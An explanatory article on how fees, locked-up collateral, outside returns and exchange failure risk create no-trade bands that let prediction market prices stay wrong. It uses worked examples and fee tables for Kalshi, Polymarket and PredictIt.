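# Why prediction market prices can stay wrong: fees, locked-up capital and counterparty risk as limits on arbitrage

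## What is arbitrage in a prediction market, and what should it do to prices?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain future event, such as who wins an election or whether a central bank cuts interest rates. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so journalists, firms and researchers commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62 percent chance. The argument for this reading is that if the price is wrong, anyone who notices can make money by trading against it, and those trades push the price back towards where it should be.

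That argument assumes that the trade is profitable. Exchanges charge fees, and they hold traders' money until the event settles, when it could be earning a return elsewhere. An exchange may also fail before it pays anyone. Any of these costs can exceed the error in the price, and then the error can remain.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, describe organised election betting on New York's curb exchanges from the 1880s to the 1940s. Most of the modern evidence comes from six venues. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa opened in 1988 for research, take real money but cap each trader at $500. Intrade was a Dublin-based commercial exchange, popular for betting on US elections, that closed in 2013. Betfair is a British exchange where customers bet against one another rather than a bookmaker; Rothschild and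 Pennock (2014) studied its prices alongside Intrade's in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*. PredictIt, which Victoria University of Wellington launched in 2014, specialises in US politics and limited each trader to $850 per contract through the 2024 election. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, and its 2024 presidential market turned over roughly $3.6 billion. Kalshi has run an exchange under the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), since November 2020, and listed its first election contracts a month before the 2024 vote.

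### Shares, bids and asks

A YES share pays $1 if the stated event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one of the two pays, so a YES and a NO together are worth $1 at settlement.

The exchange creates new shares through the same identity. In the example Polymarket gives its users, a new market has no price until one person offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO. Because the offers add up to $1, the exchange takes the dollar and gives each person the share they bid on. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) describes the dollar as held in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases it to the winner. Anyone who holds both shares can also hand them back and collect the dollar early.

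After that, people trade through an order book, which is a list of open offers. A bid is an offer to buy and an ask is an offer to sell. Someone who wants to trade immediately buys at the lowest ask or sells at the highest bid, and the gap between the two is the spread. If the best bid for YES is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37 percent, although nobody can trade at 37 cents at that moment. Every order is also equivalent to an opposite order on the other outcome. As Kalshi's *Get Multiple Market Orderbooks* explains, a bid of 7 cents for YES is the same as an ask of 93 cents for NO, so Kalshi's data feed lists only bids, and readers have to work out the asks from them.

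The price of a YES share is a decent approximation of the event's probability, and what follows treats it as one. If a trader thinks the event has probability *q*, a share is worth *q* dollars to that trader on average, so it makes sense to buy below *q* and sell above it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, point out that this assumes risk neutrality, meaning that traders care about their average gain and not about how uncertain it is. They thought this assumption reasonable because the sums were small. It is less reasonable when the event would itself make traders richer or poorer. For example, people may well pay more than the odds justify for a share that pays out in a crash, for the same reason that they buy insurance. The price also depends on how much money stands behind each belief, so it is not a simple average of opinion.

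### The complete set

Suppose an election has three candidates, exactly one of whom must win. A complete set is one YES share of each, and it pays exactly $1 whoever wins. Here are two made-up order books for that election, with prices in cents.

| Candidate | Cheap book: bid | Cheap book: ask | Dear book: bid | Dear book: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 46 | 48 | 52 | 54 |
| Brown | 28 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
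| Clark | 15 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 89 | 95 | 106 | 112 |

In the cheap book, a trader can buy all three YES shares at the asks for 95 cents and collect $1, a gain of 5 cents. In the expensive book, a trader can profit by selling all three. A trader who owns no shares does this by buying NO on each candidate, at 48, 67 and 79 cents, for a total of $1.94. Two of the three candidates must lose, so the NO shares pay $2, a gain of 6 cents. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, state the general rule that with *n* outcomes, a full set of YES shares pays 1 and a full set of NO shares pays *n* − 1.

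This is arbitrage. The trader needs no opinion about Adams, Brown or Clark. The trade also repairs the prices that made it possible, because each purchase uses up the cheapest ask and leaves a dearer one behind it, so the total climbs towards $1 until there is nothing left to earn. (If the bids add up to 98 cents and the asks to $1.02, neither trade pays, so arbitrage holds the total near $1 and no closer than the spreads allow.)

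This arbitrage can fail in two ways. First, the set may not cover every possible winner. If an unlisted fourth candidate can win, a trader who buys the cheap set is betting that they won't. Stershic and Gujral (2020) note in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* that sellers don't face this risk, because every NO share pays if an outsider wins. The Iowa markets often add a "rest of field" share to cover unlisted candidates. Second, the trades may not all go through together. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) warn in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that Polymarket fills each order separately, so a trader can end up holding only half of an arbitrage, which is a gamble.

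Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought arbitrage opportunities were very rare. They compared two exchanges at four-hour intervals during California's 2003 recall election and found almost no moment when the bid for Arnold Schwarzenegger on one was higher than the ask on the other. Two decades later, however, Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders on Polymarket took about $40 million in arbitrage profit from markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They also found that 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no questions showed a gap between the YES and NO prices at some point. Some of these gaps may be between prices that nobody could have had at the same time, because the researchers used average prices of completed trades and carried them forward for up to two and a half hours when a share did not trade. The $40 million estimate is better evidence because it is based on trades that people made.

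Arbitrage should also align prices across exchanges. Crane and Strumpf report that in the last month of the 2024 campaign, the price of a Trump victory averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket, 2.4 cents more than on Kalshi. Buying YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would then have cost about 97.6 cents, before any other costs, and paid a dollar whoever won, provided that both exchanges settled the question the same way. Prices on the two exchanges moved closely together, but the gap did not close.

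### Trading on a forecast

Prices can be wrong without creating an opportunity for arbitrage. Suppose Adams, Brown and Clark trade at 50, 31 and 19 cents, and Clark's real chance is 40 percent. Clark's price is too low, but the three prices add up to $1, so no combination of shares gives a certain profit. Stershic and Gujral point out that anyone can show objectively when a set of linked prices is wrong as a whole, while the right price for a single contract is open to debate.

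Correcting Clark's price takes an informed trade, which is a risky trade by someone with a better forecast. If the price is *p* and the trader's estimate is *q*, a YES share gains *q* − *p* on average and a NO share gains *p* − *q*. A trader who puts Clark's chance at 40% and buys at 19 cents expects to make 21 cents a share, but also expects to lose the whole 19 cents six times in ten. The buying pushes the price up, as it does in arbitrage, but the trader has no guarantee of being right.

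A political prediction market can price accurately even if many of its traders are poor forecasters who back their own side, provided that the good forecasters put enough money behind their views. Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed this idea, the marginal-trader hypothesis, in 1992 to explain the accuracy of the Iowa markets. They argued that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. Crane and Strumpf examined this using Kalshi's anonymised trading records for the 2024 election. People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Harris. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and which way they bet had no relation to the politics of their home area.

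### Full collateral

Collateral is the money a trader sets aside to guarantee payment if the bet goes wrong. Under full collateral, it equals the most that the position can lose. The US rule on clearing houses, the firms that hold traders' money and pay the winners, has similar wording in the copy on CustomsMobile, which refers to funds sufficient to cover "the maximum possible loss". In a letter to the CFTC, Kalshi (2026) described its current contracts as fully collateralised. That may change for some of them. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in September that Kalshi had asked the CFTC to let it lend to customers.

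A trader who buys YES at *p* commits *p*, the most they can lose, and one who bets against the event by buying NO commits 1 − *p*, so together they put up the full dollar. In a market with three possible outcomes, an arbitrageur might commit 95 cents to buy YES on all three and earn 5 cents, or commit $1.94 to buy NO on all three and earn 6 cents. Unless there is some way to release the money early, either arbitrageur has to wait for settlement. An informed trader can sell sooner, but earns nothing unless the price has moved the right way by then, and the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny observed in 1997 that a wrong price may get worse before it gets better.

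Full collateral also makes some errors require much more money to correct. If a YES share trades at 5 cents and the event's real chance is 8 percent, a buyer gains 3 cents on average for every 5 committed. If the real chance is 2 percent, the price is off by the same amount, but a trader correcting it has to buy NO at 95 cents to earn the same 3 cents on average, which takes nineteen times as much money. Overpriced longshots should therefore be among the errors that last.

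Wolfers and Zitzewitz found a persistent price gap on TradeSports, an early online exchange. In July 2003, a contract there paid $100 if the S&P 500 share index, then at 985, ended the year below 600. The bid was $5, while stock option prices in Chicago implied a value of about $1. Differences of this kind lasted for most of the summer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz attributed them to favourite-longshot bias, the pattern in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced, which they traced to people's habit of overvaluing small chances. That explains why someone would bid $5, but not why sellers didn't push the price down to $1. Collateral is a plausible reason, since a fully collateralised seller would have had to put up $95 for five months to earn about $4 on average. After a fee, interest on the $95 and an allowance for the risk of the exchange failing, the trade may not have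 been worthwhile. Such costs create a no-trade band around any price, a range of beliefs about the contract's value within which neither buying nor selling is worthwhile.

### Grading the prices

The same TradeSports market shows that prices can leave no room for arbitrage and still be poor forecasts. It split the index into eight ranges, and a full set of eight contracts was certain to pay $100. The bids added up to $92 and the asks to $127, so nobody could profit by buying or selling the whole set. Yet the price of the lowest range was about five times too high.

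Three measures keep these matters apart. Coherence is the property that the prices of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every case add up to $1, and it is all that arbitrage within a market can enforce. Calibration is how closely prices match frequencies: of the events priced at 70 cents, about 70 percent should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

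$$(p - o)^2$$

Researchers average this over many forecasts, and lower is better.

Suppose incumbents win fifty of a hundred two-way races. A market that prices every incumbent at 90 cents and every challenger at 10 is coherent but badly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.41. A market that prices every candidate at 50 cents is coherent and perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.25, but its prices don't distinguish one race from another. A third market prices fifty incumbents at 90 cents, of whom 45 win, and the other fifty at 10 cents, of whom 5 win. It scores 0.09. None of these markets offers an arbitrage, and only informed traders can move prices from those in the first market to those in the third.

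Real prices are only sometimes well calibrated. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports events and found prices well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not close to its end. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, treats calibration as dependent on the topic, the time left and how much people trade, so a price of 62 cents does not always indicate the same probability.

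Making prices add up to $1 does not by itself make them accurate. PredictIt's prices for the two parties in 2024 added up to more than $1, so Crane and Strumpf rescaled them before scoring them. Over the last month of the presidential race, PredictIt still scored worse, at 0.219 against 0.185 for Kalshi and 0.166 for Polymarket. This is suggestive, but it is one race with one outcome. Trump won, so the ranking mostly reflects how high each venue had priced him, and PredictIt's average was 53 percent against 57 to 60 percent on the venues without its cap. PredictIt's score was closer to Kalshi's in the two battleground states it listed (0.193 against 0.182) and nearly the same in its two Senate races (0.119 against 0.117).

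## When does a better forecast fail to pay?

A share priced below what a trader thinks it is worth may still be a poor purchase if the trader has to wait long enough for the money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents and that a trader thinks is worth 60. The trader expects to gain 10 cents whether the event settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond paying 4 percent a year would earn slightly more on the same 50 cents at much lower risk.

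### The break-even rule

Take a risk-neutral trader who buys one share at the ask and holds it until the venue pays. Six numbers decide whether the purchase is worthwhile:

- *q*, the trader's probability for the event, after allowing for whatever the market price reveals
- *a*, the ask for YES
- *φ*, the fee, as a fraction of winnings
- *r*, the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere
- *T*, the years until payment
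- *c*, the chance that the venue never pays, which is assumed to have nothing to do with the event itself

The share costs *a* today. Invested elsewhere, that money would grow to *a*(1 + *r*)^*T*. If the event happens, the share pays $1, of which 1 − *a* is winnings, and the venue keeps *φ*(1 − *a*) of that. The trader therefore receives 1 − *φ*(1 − *a*), provided that the event happens (probability *q*) and the venue survives (probability 1 − *c*). Buying beats investing elsewhere if

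$$q(1-c)\bigl(1-\varphi(1-a)\bigr) > a(1+r)^T$$

which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{a(1+r)^T}{(1-c)\bigl(1-\varphi(1-a)\bigr)}$$

A NO share wins with probability 1 − *q*. If its ask is *b*, the same steps show that buying NO pays if

$$q < 1-\frac{b(1+r)^T}{(1-c)\bigl(1-\varphi(1-b)\bigr)}$$

The beliefs between these two limits make up the no-trade band.

The rule combines two published results. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the band from waiting alone, and Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, derived the band from a fee on winnings alone. Venues that charge per trade need a slightly different formula. Waiting and fees both act like a wider spread. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) proves that, for an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price), a fee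 of *f* per share has exactly the same effect as raising the ask by *f* and lowering the bid by *f*.

### A worked example

Suppose the YES ask is 60 cents and the NO ask is 41 cents, with payment due in a year. The fee is 10 percent of winnings, PredictIt's rate according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*. (PredictIt also charges 5 percent on withdrawals, which this example ignores.) The same money would earn 5 percent elsewhere, and the chance that the venue never pays is 1 percent, a figure chosen for illustration.

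| Costs counted | Buy NO if belief is below | Buy YES if belief is above | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 0.590 | 0.600 | 1.0 points |
| Plus 10% fee on winnings | 0.564 | 0.625 | 6.1 points |
| Plus 5% outside return | 0.543 | 0.656 | 11.4 points |
| Plus 1% venue risk | 0.538 | 0.663 | 12.5 points |

A YES buyer pays a 4-cent fee on the 40-cent win, so a winning share pays 96 cents and the break-even belief rises to 0.60/0.96, or 0.625. Multiplying by 1.05 for the year's lost return raises it to 0.656, and dividing by 0.99 for the venue risk raises it to 0.663.

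The trader who puts the probability at 65 percent should therefore not buy the share at 60 cents. Its expected payment is 65 cents before costs, 62.4 cents after the fee, and 61.8 cents after also allowing for the risk that the venue fails. Investing the same 60 cents at 5 percent would return 63 cents.

Suppose every informed trader agrees that the chance is 65 percent. By the same calculation, they will buy YES only if the ask is below 58.8 cents, and NO only if its ask is below 30.7 cents, which is equivalent to a YES bid above 69.3 cents. The price can therefore stay anywhere between about 59 and 69 cents without any of them correcting it, and where it settles in that range depends on who else is trading.

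Whelan points out that the people with the most accurate beliefs don't trade. In his model the price stays close to the true probability, so their beliefs fall inside the band. The price is about right only because the optimists and pessimists who do trade are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. If those errors don't offset each other, the people who could correct the price have no reason to trade.

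### How high is the outside return?

The 5 percent figure is reasonable for a patient investor. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated the yearly return that traders required on money locked up in Polymarket shares that were nearly certain to pay out. Their averages ranged from 3.1 to 6.9 percent, depending on how they selected the prices. Those estimates already include some compensation for the risk that the platform fails, so using them alongside a separate *c* counts part of that risk twice.

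Skilled traders may need a considerably higher return. Page and Clemen observe that someone who makes 2 percent per trade, and could complete five trades before one long contract settles, gives up more than 10 percent by buying the long contract. With *r* at 10 percent, the band in the example widens to 0.516–0.694. The people best able to correct a long-range price therefore have some of the strongest reasons not to trade on it. Page and Clemen also found that two simple strategies for exploiting mispriced Intrade contracts stopped being profitable at discount rates of 15 and 25 percent. They thought such rates somewhat high, but possible for people who enjoy betting and want their money back to bet again.

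Some of these costs disappear for a trader who would keep cash on the venue anyway. That cash is already exposed to the venue's failure, and if it earns no interest, using it to buy a share gives up only the chance to make other trades. If the trader has no better trade in view, only the spread and the fee matter, and the band shrinks to 0.564–0.625.

### Short and long contracts

The fee is the same however long the contract lasts, but the outside return and the venue risk grow with time. Here is the same example at four horizons, with a 1 percent chance of venue failure each year. The last four columns show how many points each cost adds to the width of the band.

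| Time to payment | No-trade band | Spread | Fee | Outside return | Venue risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.564–0.626 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Three months | 0.558–0.634 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| One year | 0.538–0.663 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Five years | 0.415–0.839 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 29.3 | 7.0 |

With a 10 percent fee, the outside return overtakes the fee at a little under a year. With the 2 percent of winnings that Betfair charged its largest customers, according to Rothschild and Pennock, it does so after just over two months. At five years the band is so wide that one trader who thinks the chance is 42 percent and another who thinks it is 83 percent would both leave a 60-cent price alone. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, calls this a participation constraint: opportunity cost keeps people out of long markets altogether, and those markets become less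 liquid as a result. (It also tends to pull their prices towards 50 cents.)

Most trading happens shortly before resolution. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted Polymarket wallets by how heavily they had bought unlikely outcomes. The median time from purchase to resolution was 110 days for the top tenth of wallets and 19 days for the rest. Over 19 days, a 5 percent outside return raises the break-even belief in the example by less than 0.2 points, while the fee raises it by 2.5, so for these trades the fee usually determines whether a better forecast pays. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), which tested trading strategies on Polymarket data, notes that the edge many strategies aim for is comparable to the fee. For one strategy, a 1 percent fee made the median return negative, although the mean was still positive. The paper also warns that a large order uses up the cheapest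 offers and moves on to worse ones. For a big trader, *a* is therefore the average price of the whole order, which makes the band wider still.

Traders sometimes leave errors uncorrected for reasons other than cost. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts. Crane and Strumpf report that FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for those races had a Brier score of 0.192, against 0.241 for Kalshi's prices, and that a trader who believed the forecasts would have made money. Locking up capital for six days costs almost nothing, and the 24 contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, so a more likely explanation is that too few people with good forecasts were paying attention.

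### More accurate than the market, and still losing

The rule assumes the trader's forecast is correct, but a forecast can be more accurate than the market price without being correct. Suppose a YES share costs 60 cents and a forecaster says 70 percent. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score as long as the real chance is above 65 percent, halfway between the two. Being more accurate than the market therefore guarantees only half of the apparent 10-point edge. In the one-year example, this forecaster buys because 70 percent is above the break-even belief of 66.3 percent. If the real chance is 65.5 percent, the forecast was more accurate than the price, but the expected return on the trade is still lower than the forecaster could have earned elsewhere.

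When there are more than two outcomes, a better forecaster can lose money even without costs. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents. The forecaster puts them at 61, 39 and 0 percent, and the real chances are 5, 10 and 85 percent. The market and the forecaster are both badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score, mostly by giving the overpriced second outcome a lower probability. A forecaster who bets only on the largest disagreement buys the first outcome and pays 10 cents for a share worth 5 cents.

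Gu and colleagues propose betting on every outcome, in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In the example, the trader also buys NO on the second outcome, and gains far more on that bet than they lose on the first. Gu and colleagues prove that expected profit then equals the forecaster's advantage in Brier score, plus a term that grows with the disagreement between forecast and price, minus the trader's loss from moving the price. When there is a spread, the strategy buys YES only if the forecast is above the YES ask, and NO only if the forecast is below 1 minus the NO ask, as in the first row of the worked example.

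In a test with real money, an AI model started with $200 and traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80 percent. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 percent. This shows that a forecasting edge can remain profitable after fees and spreads on short trades, but the sums were tiny and a few trades produced most of the profit.

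### Selling early, posting offers and avoiding risk

The break-even rule assumes that traders hold until settlement, but Rothschild and Pennock note that this is only the latest date they get their money back. Someone who buys at 60 cents and sells at 65 a month later keeps 4.5 cents after a 10 percent fee on the profit, a return of 7.5 percent in a month. The option to sell early can only narrow the band, since the trader can still choose to hold.

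How much it narrows depends on why the price would move. Suppose no news is coming, and the trader is counting on others who also believe 65 percent to buy when the contract has three months left. Waiting costs less by then, so they will pay up to 61.6 cents. A rise from 60 to 61.6 cents over nine months is a gain of 2.7 percent, but the money could have earned 3.7 percent elsewhere. Early selling therefore helps mainly when the trader expects news or expects other people to change their minds soon. Gu and colleagues explain that a trader who holds needs a better estimate of the truth than the current price, while one who trades in and out needs a better estimate of the next price.

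Closing a position early at a profit is hard. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test of AI models trading on Kalshi, the models closed between 51 and 83 percent of their positions before settlement. These early exits generally earned less than positions held to settlement, and for most models they lost money on average. Most of the settled positions were bets on the weather, so the result may not apply to political markets.

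A trader can also post an offer and wait for someone to accept it. In the one-year example, bidding 59 cents for YES lowers the break-even belief from 0.663 to 0.653, and bidding 40 cents for NO raises the lower limit from 0.538 to 0.549. The band narrows by about 2 points, and by more on venues that charge only the person who accepts. But other people choose when to accept, and they are keener to sell at 59 cents just after bad news, so the trader gets the share more often when it is worth less. This offsets some of the saving and can exceed it. Most wallets also trade mainly by accepting other people's offers. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, the median wallet did 12 to 13 percent of its trading through offers it had posted.

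Risk aversion does not change the edges of the band. Whelan derived his limits for traders with logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution in which each extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. The limits match the risk-neutral ones because the first share is too small a gamble to matter to someone with no related bets. Caution does reduce how much people buy. Under Whelan's formula, a trader with $10,000 who believes the probability is 65 percent would spend $1,250 on YES shares at 60 cents if there were no fee. With a 10 percent fee on winnings, and ignoring the wait, the trader would spend $667 at that price, about $155 at 62 cents and nothing at 62.6 cents. A handful of cautious traders may therefore stop buying before the price reaches the edge of the band, leaving it wrong even when correcting it would be profitable.

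## How do different kinds of fee change the price?

The example above used a fee of 10 percent of winnings. Most large exchanges now charge on each trade instead, and the fee for buying a share depends heavily on the share's price.

### The cost at 5, 50 and 95 cents

If the fee is 10 percent of winnings, a trader who buys a share at 5 cents pays 9.5 cents if it wins, while one who buys at 95 cents pays half a cent. If both prices are right, the average fee is the same, a little under half a cent per share, because the 5-cent share wins only one time in twenty.

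A flat fee takes the same number of cents from every share. InGame (2026) lists the brokerage app Robinhood at 2 cents per contract. Kalshi and Polymarket use a fee that varies with the price *p*:

$$\text{fee per share} = \theta\, p(1-p)$$

where *θ* is a rate that the exchange sets. This fee is highest at 50 cents and shrinks towards zero at either end. Polymarket also has a separate US exchange, and in April 2026 Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* set a fee of 0.1 percent of the amount paid.

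The table gives the average cost of buying one share and holding it to settlement, assuming the price is right. The figures in brackets are percentages of the purchase price.

| Type of fee | At 5 cents | At 50 cents | At 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of winnings | 0.48¢ (9.5%) | 2.50¢ (5%) | 0.48¢ (0.5%) |
| 2% of winnings | 0.10¢ (1.9%) | 0.50¢ (1%) | 0.10¢ (0.1%) |
| Flat 2 cents | 2.00¢ (40%) | 2.00¢ (4%) | 2.00¢ (2.1%) |
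| 7% × *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.33¢ (6.65%) | 1.75¢ (3.5%) | 0.33¢ (0.35%) |
| 5% × *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.24¢ (4.75%) | 1.25¢ (2.5%) | 0.24¢ (0.25%) |
| 0.1% of amount paid | 0.005¢ (0.1%) | 0.05¢ (0.1%) | 0.095¢ (0.1%) |
| 5% on withdrawal | 0.25¢ (5%) | 2.50¢ (5%) | 4.75¢ (5%) |

The withdrawal fee applies to the trader's own stake as well as the profit, so it takes a larger part of the profit on near-certain shares. Someone who deposits 95 cents, buys one share, wins and withdraws the dollar gets 95 cents back. A trader who keeps reinvesting pays the fee only once, so it matters less to frequent traders.

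A commission on net winnings costs the same as a fee on winnings for someone who holds a single share, but much less for someone who holds shares in several outcomes of one market, because losses on the other shares reduce the amount the exchange charges on. In the cheap book for Adams, Brown and Clark, a complete set cost 95 cents and paid $1. A 10 percent commission on the net gain takes half a cent of the 5-cent profit. A 10 percent fee on the winning share's profit takes 5.2 cents if Adams wins, 7 if Brown does and 8.3 if Clark does, so the arbitrage loses money whoever wins.

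Fees per trade are relatively expensive for people who sell early. Under the 7 percent formula, a trader who accepts an offer at 50 cents and later sells to a bid at 55 pays fees of 1.75 cents and 1.73 cents, or about 70 percent of the 5-cent gain. A 10 percent fee on winnings would take half a cent.

### Fee schedules in late 2026

| Exchange and market | Fee for accepting an offer | Fee for posting one | Withdrawal fee | Date | No-trade band |
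|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, most markets | 7% × *p*(1 − *p*) | None, or 1.75% × *p*(1 − *p*) | $2 in 2022 | August 2026 | 4.4 points |
| Polymarket, elections | 5% × *p*(1 − *p*) | None | None | From 20 November 2026 | 3.4 points |
| Polymarket, other politics | 1% × *p*(1 − *p*) | None | None | From 20 November 2026 | 1.5 points |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | None | None | None | From 20 November 2026 | 1.0 point |
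| PredictIt | 10% of profit | 10% of profit | 5% | Early 2026 | 6.1 points |

The last column repeats the earlier example, with YES at 60 cents and NO at 41, for a trader who accepts offers. It counts only the spread and the trading fee.

Kalshi's *Fees* explains that charges differ between markets and that some markets also charge people who post offers. The 7 percent formula appears in the schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in 2022, and River Markets, a vendor, gave the same rate in August 2026, along with the 1.75 percent rate for posted offers. There are exceptions. In June, Oddpool listed half rates on contracts about the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices and no fee on a handful of others. Kalshi also rounds each fee up to the next cent, so a single 5-cent share costs a full cent in fees, or 20 percent of the stake. (Oddpool notes that Kalshi refunds the excess each month to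 users for whom it comes to more than $10.)

Polymarket's 5 percent rate applies to elections, sports, finance and technology, and its 1 percent rate applies to economics, culture and weather. Until 20 November, the rate was 4 percent for all politics except geopolitics, so the change raised fees on elections and cut them sharply on other political questions. The PredictIt figures come from InGame. PredictIt's fee on each winning share helps explain why its prices added up to more than $1.

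### A model of fees and prices

Whelan asks what fees do to a market that would otherwise be accurate. In his model, many traders each have their own estimate of an event's probability. The estimates are spread symmetrically around the true probability *π*, so the traders are right on average. Their wealth has nothing to do with their beliefs, and they all have logarithmic utility. Without fees, a trader with wealth *w* and estimate *q* buys

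$$x = w\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

A negative number of YES shares means NO shares. The numerator is the trader's expected profit per share, and the denominator measures the share's risk. The price settles where purchases of YES equal purchases of NO. Because the optimists and pessimists mirror each other, that price is *p* = *π*.

With a flat fee *F* on both sides, a YES buyer pays *p* + *F*, a NO buyer pays 1 − *p* + *F*, and anyone whose estimate is within *F* of the price stays out. The expected profits of the remaining optimists and pessimists still mirror each other, but their risks no longer do. At a price of 10 cents with a 1-cent fee, the bottom of the fraction is 0.11 × 0.89 for a YES buyer and 0.09 × 0.91 for a NO buyer. An optimist therefore buys 16 percent fewer shares than an equally confident pessimist, and the price of YES has to fall slightly to balance the market. At 50 cents,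 the two risks are equal and the price stays right.

Whelan shows that equal trading fees preserve the true price exactly at 50 cents and only approximately at other prices, though Whelan writes in the abstract simply that they preserve it.

A fee on winnings charges the two sides different amounts per winning share because their potential winnings differ. At a price of 10 cents, a 7 percent fee takes 6.3 cents from a winning YES share and 0.7 cents from a winning NO share. NO shares win nine times as often, which offsets most of the difference. YES buyers need an estimate above 10.67 percent and NO buyers need one below 9.37 percent, so the fee drives away slightly more optimists than pessimists. The optimists who stay also increase their purchases less for each extra percentage point in their estimate. Both effects push the price of an unlikely event below its true probability and, by symmetry,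 the price of a likely event above it.

In Whelan's numerical examples, traders' estimates for an event with a 10 percent chance of happening are spread evenly from 1 to 19 percent. Solving his equations for that event gives the following results.

| Fee | Price of YES | Average loss on YES, per dollar paid | Average loss on NO, per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0¢ | 0 | 0 |
| Flat 1 cent on both sides | 9.6¢ | 5.9¢ | 1.5¢ |
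| 7% × *p*(1 − *p*) on both sides | 9.8¢ | 3.7¢ | 0.9¢ |
| 7% of winnings | 9.9¢ | 5.0¢ | 0.8¢ |
| 14% × *p*(1 − *p*), winners only | 10.3¢ | 3.9¢ | 1.0¢ |

These four fees would raise roughly the same revenue across contracts at all prices. The fee on winnings moves the price less than either of the equal trading fees. None of the four moves it by more than half a cent, so the type of fee barely affects the price in this model. Fees matter more because they widen the no-trade band.

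### Why longshots lose more after fees

Fees cost longshot buyers more per dollar because their shares are cheap. If the price is about right, a flat fee costs both sides *F* per share on average, so the loss rates are

$$\frac{F}{\pi+F}\ \text{ for YES} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{F}{1-\pi+F}\ \text{ for NO}$$

With a 1-cent fee and a 10 percent event, these come to about 9 percent and 1 percent. The small fall in the YES price reduces the first figure to the 5.9 percent in the table. For the least likely events, Whelan finds losses of about 25 percent under the flat fee, even though the price falls to about 15 percent below the true probability. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee shrinks along with the price, so the loss rate never rises much above 3.8 percent.

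An exchange can't easily fix this by charging lower fees on longshots. The last row of the table shows a fee that only winners pay and that takes a smaller part of the profit from cheap shares. This attracts more longshot buyers, who bid the price above the true probability and lose most of the benefit. At least one exchange has tried something similar. Crypto.com charges winners a fee that varies with the contract's value, according to whirligigbear's *A quick survey of prediction market fees*.

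Low returns on longshots therefore don't prove that longshots are overpriced. In most of Whelan's cases they are slightly underpriced, and buyers still do worse on them. Real markets also seem to have a pricing error. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a clear favourite-longshot bias in data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. In the paper's 2025 version, expensive contracts earned small positive returns, which fees alone can't explain, since both sides lose on average in the fee model. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* reports that longshot buyers on Polymarket also lose money in markets without reported fees.

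A parlay is a bundle of bets that pays only if all of them win, so it usually has long odds. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) covers about $7.1 billion of Kalshi parlay bets since September 2025. On those estimates, fees were about 5.6 percent of the money staked, compared with 3.5 percent for a 50-cent share under Kalshi's formula.

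### Makers and takers

A maker posts an offer, and a taker accepts it. When Whelan wrote his paper in 2023, Kalshi charged both sides of a trade the same fee. Makers now pay a quarter of the taker rate in some markets and nothing in many others. They once paid a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which InGame points out was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. Since 21 August, Kalshi has charged parlay makers half the taker rate, except on some American football parlays (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

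Taker fees make small errors last longer because taking an offer is the quickest way to correct a price. Suppose the best bid for YES on Kalshi is 49 cents, the best ask is 50, and news raises the event's real chance to 51.5 percent. Without a fee, traders would immediately buy every share on offer at 50 and 51 cents. With a taker fee of 1.75 cents per share, buying at 50 loses a quarter of a cent on average, so nobody does it.

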